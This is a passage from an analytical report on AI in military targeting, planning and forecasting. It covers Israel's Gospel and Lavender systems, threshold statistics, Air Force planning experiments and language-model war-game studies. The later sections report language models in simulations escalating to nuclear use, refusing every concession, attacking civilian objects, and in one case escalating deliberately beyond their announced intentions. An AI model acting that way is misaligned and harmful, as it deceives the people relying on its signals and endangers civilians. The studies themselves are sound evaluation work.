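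"Unlabelled" does not mean "confirmed civilian". Take the hypothetical region of 1,000,000 adults and 2,000 fighters again, and suppose the army knows 400 of the fighters. The other 1,600 are somewhere among the 999,600 unlabelled people. If the developers simply treat all of those as civilians, the software learns to predict who is on the army's list, which is a different thing from who is a fighter. As long as the 400 are typical of all fighters, the two are related by a simple formula:

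P(L | x) = c × P(F | x)

Here x is a person's features, L means the army lists the person as a fighter, F means the person is one, and c is the share of fighters the army knows, which is 400 / 2,000 = 0.2. A raw score of 0.18 then means that 90 per cent of people with those features are fighters. But nobody knows c, because nobody knows how many fighters remain undiscovered. If the region had only 1,000 fighters, c would be 0.4, and the same raw score would mean 45 per cent.

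The formula also fails if the 400 are not typical. An army is likely to know the fighters who hold rank or use their phones a lot, so the software may be good at finding others like them but bad at finding recruits who rarely use a phone.

A lack of confirmed civilians in the data is also a problem, because software can learn to tell a fighter from a policeman only if somebody has labelled some policemen as civilians. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the Gospel's developers had data on the targets analysts had accepted but not on those they had rejected. The rejected cases would have been especially useful because they had looked enough like targets for somebody to examine them.

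Multiplying every score by the same unknown c does not change their order, so the software can still rank the people more likely to be fighters nearer the top. Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is therefore too harsh a judgment of the statistics. But the software cannot confirm that any of these people is a fighter, and somebody has to decide how far down the ranking to go.

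### What a lower threshold adds

Suppose a strict threshold flags half of the region's 2,000 fighters and wrongly flags one civilian in a thousand. The loose threshold in the table, taken from the earlier base-rate example, flags 90 per cent of fighters and one civilian in a hundred.

| | Fighters | Others | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 1,000 | 998 | 50% |
| Loose threshold | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
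| People added by loosening | 800 | 8,982 | 8% |

Loosening the threshold nearly doubles the number of fighters on the list and multiplies the number of civilians by ten. Only about 8 per cent of the people it adds are fighters, compared with 15 per cent of the whole list, because the people who most resembled known fighters were already on it. An officer who asks what share of the list are fighters will be told 15 per cent, and may not realise that the share among the new additions is only about half that. If the list was last checked under the strict threshold, the officer may even be told 50 per cent.

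Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which statistics cannot determine. Loosening it adds about 11 civilians for each extra fighter, so it makes sense only if missing a fighter is at least 11 times as bad as wrongly flagging a civilian. The loose threshold may be reasonable if an analyst properly investigates every flagged person, because a wrong flag then leads to some hours of work and an intrusion into somebody's privacy. If nobody investigates, a wrong flag can lead to a civilian's death, and even the strict threshold would be indefensible, since half the people it flags are civilians.

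By the same reasoning, acting against a person is worthwhile only when the probability that they are a fighter exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of acting against a real fighter and C is the harm of acting against a civilian. If C is nine times as large as B, the threshold is 90 per cent. Engineers can estimate the probability, but B and C are value judgements, and whoever sets the threshold makes them, knowingly or not. The rule does not settle whether the law allows an attack on such a basis.

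### The Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of armed forces making these choices, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends objects such as tunnels, launchers and buildings. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems, reported that the Gospel combines hundreds of predictive algorithms and draws on a store of intelligence called "the pool". One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

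Recommendations that an analyst approves go into the target bank, the military's stock of targets ready for attack. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each one with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. The bank ran low after the first wave of bombing in October 2023, and the Gospel refilled it. Aviv Kohavi, who was chief of staff until early 2023, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, whereas the machine produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. "Helped" could mean that the software found the target or only that an analyst consulted the software.

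The IDF confirm that the Gospel fuses data and suggests objects with a greater potential of a link to an armed group. They say the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion. Israeli reserve officers have since described a queue of candidates ranked by probability and importance. One said that a candidate below 80 per cent would not normally be worth investigating, but that users could lower this limit in wartime. This is a threshold for investigation, which is much easier to defend than one for attack, provided the investigation takes place.

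The software's accuracy matters less if the criterion for a target is very broad. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, sorts the targets in Gaza into four categories: ordinary military targets, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" such as high-rises and public buildings. Its sources said attacks on power targets were mainly meant to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target, but a former intelligence official told the magazine that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. If any such link is enough, even error-free software will recommend nearly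 every building. No published figure shows how many of the 1,329 the Gospel suggested.

### Lavender

Lavender became public in April 2024 through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant.

In earlier wars, the officers said, senior commanders were the only people the military bombed in their homes, and intelligence staff built the case against each one individually. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military decided to treat members of Hamas's military wing of any rank as targets. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them. Lavender supplied the names, as many as 37,000 at its peak.

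B. added that the number kept changing because it depended on where they "set the bar". The 37,000 is therefore the length of a list at one setting, not a count of fighters or deaths. Nobody has published how many of these people Israel attacked, and the sources disagree on when the attacks happened. One said the military was tracking everyone on the list some weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two.

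B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. At times the military also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. If Lavender behaved like the hypothetical classifier, the names added by lowering the threshold were the least reliable on the list.

According to the sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that the system had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The military then authorised sweeping use of the list. The 90 per cent figure is the best-known measure of the system's accuracy, and this kind of test is better than a detection rate because it directly measures how many flagged people belong on the list. With a sample of 300, chance would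 shift the result by only three or four percentage points. A 10 per cent error rate across all 37,000 names would still mean about 3,700 mistakes.

The real number was probably higher. A sample taken at one threshold cannot show how many of the names added by a lower threshold are wrong. The check also reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. They may also have used much of the same intelligence that produced the scores, and so repeated some of its errors.

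The Israeli military rejects most of this. Fortune (2024) reported that it first responded by saying it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. Fortune also cautioned that the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified. The military's fuller statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence and does not mention a score or a threshold.

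| | +972 Magazine's sources | Washington Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating from 1 to 100 | A percentage score for likely membership | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Size of the list | Up to 37,000 | No total | Deny that such a kill list exists |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is male | Three minutes to five hours; sometimes no corroboration | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an officer |
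| Civilian deaths allowed for one junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 | About 15, citing the Israeli group Breaking the Silence | No fixed number; a separate assessment for each strike |

The evidence favours the journalists' claim that a score exists. In the 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the Unit 8200 officer described software that rates people by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Three people familiar with the systems also described the scores to the Washington Post, although some of them may also have been sources for +972 Magazine.

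The dispute over human review is harder to resolve, partly because the IDF statement sets out regulations while the officers describe what they did and saw. Both can be accurate if units broke or relaxed the rules. The Washington Post's account suggests that practice varied a great deal. A Lavender prediction originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm it, and the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. These accounts support +972 Magazine's most damaging claim, but it did not hold for all analysts, since some spent hours on a single target.

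The length of the list limits how many people could have had the longer review. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre. If all of them had vetted names for 12 hours a day, they would have needed about half a day for 37,000 reviews of three minutes each, and more than seven weeks for 37,000 reviews of five hours each. An army that wants to attack thousands of junior militants within a few weeks has to give most of them a review close to the shorter length.

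Senior commanders could not easily compensate, because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew which kind of source a finding came from.

Some analysts doubt that the software recommended targets. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), says the software may have only processed intelligence and pointed to areas of interest, while humans created the targets. The European Institute of the Mediterranean's yearbook (IEMed, 2025) takes the intermediate view that the systems help build target profiles, which people then analyse. The distinction makes little difference to the man in the profile if an analyst looks him up because Lavender scored him highly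 and then checks only his sex. In that case, the score has worked as a recommendation, whatever the military calls the database.

### "Where's Daddy?"

After a system scores a person, an air force still needs to know where to drop the bomb. The system that Israeli officers called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of people on the target list and alerted an officer when one of those people entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details.

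The tool locates a phone without assessing its owner, so it carries over every mistake on the list and adds others. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Human Rights Watch says that neither phone masts nor a phone's GPS data are accurate enough on their own for a precision attack. If nine names in ten were right, nine alerts in ten correctly placed the man at home, and the errors were unrelated, 81 per cent of the resulting strikes would hit the right man at the right address. +972 Magazine's sources said that on several occasions a house was struck when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

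Facial recognition could remove some of these errors. The Washington Post reported that the military obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and compared them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

Deciding whom to track had much the same effect as setting a threshold. One source told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. If he is right, a fairly junior officer widened the group of people whom Israel might bomb in their homes, for a reason unrelated to new evidence about them.

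The military could then attack a located target only if the expected number of civilian deaths was within the permitted limit. B. said that the limit for a junior militant was 15 in the first week, fell to five and later rose again. When it was five, he said, they could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The sources said the military sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. The IDF deny carrying out strikes by category without assessing each one.

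### Language models that rank targets

Newer systems also work on text. Unit 8200 has developed a language model trained on intercepted Arabic, according to IEMed. An internal audit found that some of the unit's earlier language software misunderstood slang, and the software could not distinguish a conversation about watermelons from one in which Hamas members used the word as code for a bomb.

In March 2026 an American defence official described a different use to the magazine MIT Technology Review. Staff might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system on a classified network and ask it which to strike first. Humans would then vet the answer. The magazine's article, *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026), does not present this as an account of any particular strike. The same month, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command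 wrote on X that humans would always make the final decisions but that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote his post.

Retired commanders have defended a similar division of labour. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the process from AI that controls it. Ranking targets can make this distinction hard to draw. If staff have time to examine only 50 of 500 targets, the software largely decides which 50 they see, even though a human approves every strike.

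A language model also makes different errors from a classifier. A fixed classifier normally gives the same record the same score each time, and developers can use labelled examples to measure how often it fails in conditions such as snow. A language model's ranking can change with the wording of the request or the order in which the targets appear, and it often changes from one run to the next. Its errors are also difficult to measure, because there may be no correct order to compare the ranking with. Which target to strike first depends on what the commander wants to achieve, and if the request does not state that, the ranking will depend on assumptions that nobody chose.

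The threshold can disappear when a language model compiles the list of targets. If an officer asks for the ten most important targets, the model will usually supply ten, even if only four have good evidence behind them. It may also drop an entry from a long list, or shorten "possible command post" to "command post" in its summary. Its errors may come with several sentences of justification, where a classifier's false alarm comes with only a number. The Brennan Center warns that such models generate false or misleading analysis that sounds persuasive, which makes commanders and analysts more likely to accept it. The reasons the model gives may also differ from what produced the ranking.

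Staff can catch some of these errors by having the model rank the list several times, shuffling it before each run, and distrusting the position of any target that moves a lot. They can also write down the commander's criteria, let ordinary software calculate the order, and use the language model only to find the relevant passages in the files. Keeping the original scores and their sources beside each entry would show which targets are based on weak evidence. None of these checks would remove a civilian whom a classifier has wrongly put on the list, because the language model only ranks the entries.

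## Recommending courses of action and predicting what an adversary will do

A commander with a ranked list of targets must still decide which forces to send, in what order, and what to do when the enemy responds. To work that out, staff draft several courses of action and test each one against a forecast of the enemy's behaviour. In experiments, software now drafts workable plans in under a minute. It is much harder to test whether such a plan would succeed, because that depends on how the enemy reacts.

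### How staff make a plan

American planning starts with mission analysis, in which staff read the orders, the intelligence and the commander's guidance, and state the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this step, describes what staff have to write down, including the tasks, the limits on how to carry them out, the facts they can rely on, the assumptions they need in order to keep planning, and the information the commander still lacks. Mistakes here carry over into the rest of the planning. If staff record an unconfirmed report as a fact, for example, every option they draft later may rely on it.

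Intelligence officers then set out what the enemy could do. By convention, they describe at least the most likely action and the most dangerous one, which may be unlikely but would do the most damage.

Other staff draft their own side's options. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early AI planner whose instructions include the usual tests for an option. Each option must be feasible with the available time and forces, acceptable in its likely losses and use of resources, suitable for the mission, and clearly different from the other options. The last test is easy to neglect, but it matters because a commander who is given three versions of the same plan has no real choice.

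Officers then war-game each option, playing the two sides move by move and noting where the option fails. Finally, they score the options and compare them. For example, staff planning a river crossing might give each option a score out of 10 against each enemy action.

| | Enemy stays in its defences (most likely) | Enemy counterattacks (most dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: cross quickly at one bridge | 8 | 2 |
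| Option B: cross at two bridges and keep a reserve | 6 | 5 |

If p is the probability of a counterattack, the average score is 8 − 6p for option A and 6 − p for option B. Option A scores higher when p is below 0.4, and option B when p is above it. A forecast that rises from 30 to 50 per cent therefore changes the recommendation from A to B, even if nothing about the commander's own forces has changed. A cautious commander might choose B even at 30 per cent, because A scores only 2 if the counterattack happens, and the average may not reflect how bad that would be.

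### Software that drafts and plays out plans

Goecks and Waytowich, who worked at the US Army's research laboratory, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain, and the position of every unit on both sides. The model gave each friendly unit one command, and a modified version of the video game StarCraft II simulated the battle. For each version of their system, they generated five plans and ran each ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times.

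The plans took seconds to produce, but they led to the loss of more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because the model gave orders only once, at the start, while the human could steer units throughout the battle. The enemy was also very simple, with units that went to fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol and fired at whatever came into range. The experiment showed that a language model of that time could turn a mission into sensible orders, but it did not test the model against an opponent that could adapt its plans.

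Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, aims to bring such tools into real headquarters. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the unit wanted Thunderforge to draft operations plans and orders, war-game courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. The contractor is Scale AI, and the first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, the Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. The only public performance figure comes from a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The advertisement gives no method for measuring the 36 per cent, and a staff that plans faster may still produce a worse plan.

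MA-Bench is more informative, although most of its authors also work for Scale AI. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of which were incomplete or contradicted each other. They also wrote 1,257 requirements for a good mission analysis. Twenty language models then wrote analyses, and another model graded them. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements.

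The models did much better at repeating information than at drawing conclusions from it. On average they met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document stated. They were particularly weak at identifying what the commander would need to know (31 per cent) and which decisions lay ahead (38 per cent). At least 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one scenario the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". A planner could not use that phrase to arrange overflight or basing, though a reader would see nothing wrong with it.

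Each analysis also contained three to five mistakes from a list the experts had drawn up in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Having the models reason for longer made little difference. These scores are hard to interpret as a grade. Human staff also miss things, but none wrote analyses for comparison, and four qualified planners who graded a sample agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the pattern suggests that when checking such a document, looking for omissions is more important than looking for false sentences.

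CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, concludes that access to data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because units keep much of what planners need in their own slides and spreadsheets, where the software can't reach it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) calls the idea of software that takes a headquarters through the whole planning process "largely unexplored".

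### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The most direct comparisons between AI and human planners come from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, software companies built small tools for one part of the planning process and tested them with military crews. In May 2026, a larger event, MASH, combined three of these tools.

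| Experiment | What the tools did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Listed possible actions, from attack to rescue | Crews decided seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions; errors similar to humans' |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for humans | Accuracy similar to humans' |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafted courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for humans |
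| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six assignments in the time of one | No figure published |

In the first sprint, crews worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The crews had some practice by the second scenario, but that is unlikely to have made them seven times faster.

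The number of options is harder to value. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It also mentions a case where 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 300 solutions are valid, 90 are not, and a crew that spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice the crew would look at only the top few options, so the order in which the software lists them matters more than how many there are.

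In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten options where the human team produced three, but that some of the software's options needed changes before they would work. For instance, it might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. An expert would probably spot that mistake at once, but someone tired or inexperienced might miss it.

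The third-sprint comparison of 97 per cent with 48 per cent in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* needs the most care. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews had to remember about 20 pages of briefing material, whereas the winning company had converted all of it into a form its software could read.

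The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for human teams in general. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best team, or the average tool with the average team. A large gap might well remain, because computers are good at keeping track of every missile's range and every aircraft's fuel. The result is good evidence that software can assemble a workable plan from reliable data faster than a crew under pressure, and with fewer mistakes.

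Drafting options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle planning. If software performed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all 13 right 67 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 13). This is why the 2026 experiment with three linked tools is important. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and could do five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data were still being analysed and that early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

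In the third sprint, "viable and tactically valid" meant that the aircraft had enough fuel, the weapon suited the target and the timing worked. A plan can meet all those conditions and still be what the enemy expects, and the sprint did not test whether a plan would defeat an enemy who reacted to it. The organisers seem to be moving towards this problem, as a sprint in July 2026 concentrated on game theory and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which contains no performance figures.

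### Three things that "prediction" can mean

Testing a plan against an enemy requires some prediction of what the enemy will do, and the word covers three quite different tasks.

The simplest kind of prediction is extrapolating movement. A column driving along a road at 30 kilometres an hour will be 10 kilometres further on in 20 minutes. If the estimate of its speed is wrong by 5 kilometres an hour, the forecast will be wrong by about 1.7 kilometres after 20 minutes and twice that after 40. Software does this well over short periods, because vehicles cannot change speed or leave the road at will. At a junction, however, the forecast depends on what the driver decides.

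Another task is forecasting how often something will happen, such as attacks in a district. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in a given period is

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the average number of attacks per period. A district with three attacks in 30 days has an average of 0.2 per two days, so the chance of an attack in the next two days is about 18 per cent. Real systems vary λ with the season, the weather and recent events. Such a forecast can help a commander decide where to station medical helicopters, even if nobody knows what any particular insurgent intends. It is also testable, because attacks should follow about 18 per cent of all the forecasts that put the chance at 18 per cent.

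The hardest task is predicting a deliberate choice, such as whether a general will counterattack across a river or a government will carry out a threat. The decision may occur only once, leaving no similar cases to check the forecast against.

Raven Sentry, which American intelligence officers in Kabul began developing in 2019, estimated how likely insurgent attacks were on particular district and provincial centres. It combined records of earlier attacks with unclassified data such as weather, news reports and commercial satellite images. Thomas Spahr wrote in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, that the system had reached an accuracy of 70 per cent by October 2020. He considered it similar in accuracy to human analysts but much faster. The Economist, also in 2024, explained that the figure meant an attack followed about 70 per cent of the time when the software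 put its probability in the highest band, 80 to 90 per cent.

This is a measure of precision, the share of warnings that proved right, and it suggests that the software was somewhat overconfident. It does not measure how many attacks came without a warning. A rate of 70 per cent is also less impressive in a district that suffers an attack most weeks, because a forecaster who always predicts one there will often be right. If a garrison responds to a warning by reinforcing its checkpoints, and the insurgents call off the attack as a result, the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

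### Can software anticipate a deliberate choice?

Sceptics have a good argument that it cannot, which rests on four premises.

One problem with predicting an adversary's decisions is that there are too few cases to learn from. A model can learn from thousands of roadside bombs, but a given government may have decided to start a war once or never. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired general, raised this problem about China, which has not recently fought a major regional war that outsiders could study. Analysts can add decisions by other countries and leaders, but the more cases they add, the less those cases resemble the one they care about.

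The enemy also controls some of the evidence. Pattern-of-life software looks for unusual behaviour, so an enemy who knows this can disguise preparations for an attack as a routine exercise. Earlier exercises that led to no attack help with this, because the software learns from them to treat troop movements near the border as normal.

An opponent can also adapt to being predicted. Suppose an attacker can cross a river at a bridge or a ford, and the defender can guard only one of them. An unguarded bridge is worth 3 to the attacker, an unguarded ford is worth 1, and a guarded crossing is worth nothing. If the attacker takes the bridge with probability p, the defender expects to lose 1 − p by guarding the bridge and 3p by guarding the ford. The attacker's safest method is to make these losses equal, which gives p = 1/4. Even a forecaster who knew this method could be right at most 75 per cent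 of the time, by always predicting the ford. And if the defender acted on that forecast by always guarding the ford, the attacker would notice and take the bridge.

A simulated enemy tends to reflect the assumptions of whoever built it. If American officers write the rules for a simulated Chinese commander, or a language model is trained mostly on English-language sources about strategy, the simulated commander may make the decisions an American would make with Chinese equipment. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, acknowledged this risk when he described plans to use AI on both sides of war games. "Adversaries may think differently than we do," he said, according to Losey's report.

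All four premises are true to some degree, but such forecasts can still be useful because an enemy's freedom is limited. An army without bridging equipment cannot cross where there is no bridge, and one with fuel for two days cannot plan a week's advance. Many commanders also have habits, and most do not choose their moves at random. Even the river example allows a forecast of 75 per cent, which is much better than a coin toss. The argument does show, however, that it is a mistake to prepare only for the most likely action.

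*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well AI anticipates choices. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time. Before each move, a model had to forecast its opponent's move and then announce its own intention, which it was free to ignore. Payne placed the possible actions on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with nuclear threats starting at 125 and the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450.

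In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These results are fairly good, given that opponents often didn't do what they had announced. The models mostly based their forecasts on how each opponent had behaved before, which is also why they failed when an opponent's behavior changed.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 could show restraint for a long time and then suddenly escalate to the nuclear level. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took an unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. An average error of 85 points therefore gives a commander little reassurance,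 because most turns in a crisis are uneventful and a forecaster can predict all of those well but miss the one that matters.

The games also involved deception and projection. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 attributed this escalation to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning shows it was deliberate. All the players were language models, so the results do not establish how well the same systems would anticipate a human leader, who would have fears, domestic rivals and private information that these players lacked.

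War games can be useful without predicting what an enemy will do. A staff that plays an option against many different simulated enemies may discover a threat nobody had considered, and can then prepare for it without knowing how likely it is. The Air Force wants AI agents to represent every entity in a game and react in real time, which would allow far more runs than human players could manage. But if the same model plays the enemy in every run, all the results depend on one set of assumptions about the enemy. The staff would learn more from fewer runs against several opponents whose decisions reflect different assumptions, including human experts on the country in question.

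### Language models in simulated wars

When a language model plays a leader or recommends what a leader should do, its tendencies matter as well as its forecasts. In Payne's games, the models escalated readily. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

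Even when losing, no model in any game chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference.

The models were playing a game that someone had to win, and nobody would die if they lost, so these figures do not show how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. Human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in office. The models' refusal to concede is more worrying for a decision support system, because a commander who asks for options needs to see the ones that involve backing down.

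Payne summarizes two earlier studies with similar findings, both from 2024 and using models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were considerably more aggressive than the experts and did not consider differences between opponents.

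In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models comply with the law of armed conflict when they choose what to do, using 136 scenarios from wars since 1945. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons to prevent misuse, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. Experts in military law marked the legal limits in each scenario. The strongest commercial models mostly stayed within those limits, but small models designed to run on equipment in the field broke them in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Requiring a model to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations.

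Li and colleagues also removed 20 to 80 per cent of the information in each scenario, and the quality of decisions dropped sharply. The two weaknesses could easily occur together, because a unit that has lost its connection to headquarters would have to rely on a small model on its own computers and would also be short of information.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied model behaviour over the course of a conflict by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play the opposing nations in 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world. All three models chose to attack civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times, so an armed force's choice of model affects how much risk to civilians it accepts.

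Drinkall gave every possible attack a value for the civilian casualties it would cause. The average value of the attacks the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of only the first move would have missed this increase. It may have happened because a model treats the attacks already in its record of the conflict as a guide to what is acceptable, as human staff can also do. Drinkall tested public versions of the models, which are now outdated, and does not claim that the results predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. An armed force could run the same test on its own system before relying on it.

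### How a forecast can help cause the attack it predicts

Unlike the weather, an enemy can see how people respond to a forecast. In a hypothetical example, country A's analysts put the chance that neighbouring country B will attack this month at 10 per cent. Their warning software raises an alert before 80 per cent of attacks, but also in 20 per cent of quiet months. B begins a large military exercise and the software raises an alert. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is now about 31 per cent. A moves a brigade to the border as a precaution.

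B had planned only an exercise. Its analysts had put the chance of an attack by A at 10 per cent. They now reason that a country preparing to attack would move a brigade as A has 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful country would do so 30 per cent of the time. That raises their estimate to 25 per cent, and B calls up its reserves.

A's software registers B's mobilisation. Its developers, too, have assumed that a country mobilises before 90 per cent of attacks and in 30 per cent of other cases, so its estimated probability of an attack rises from 31 to 57 per cent. The software now shows two separate signs of an attack, but B mobilised because of A's brigade. If a peaceful but frightened B would also mobilise 90 per cent of the time after such a move, the mobilisation is no evidence either way about whether B plans to attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 31 per cent.

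A may now consider striking first, and B has the same reason to do so. If B strikes, the forecast will be recorded as correct. If developers then train the next version on that record, it will learn to associate exercises with attacks and will warn of an attack sooner next time.

The calculation went wrong because it left out A's own deployment. A's staff could enter their own movements into the system and ask for two forecasts, one if the brigade moves and one if it stays. They could also choose precautions that are hard to mistake for preparations for an offensive, such as digging trenches instead of bringing up bridging equipment, and tell B what they are doing. Warnings intended to deter may not help. In Payne's simulations, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

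Human analysts can make this mistake without software. But an analyst who has watched the crisis develop may remember that the brigade moved first, whereas an officer who sees only a figure of 57 per cent cannot tell how much of it is a reaction to A's own move. The faster both sides update their estimates and respond, the less time anyone has to check this.

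## What advice from a machine does to human judgement

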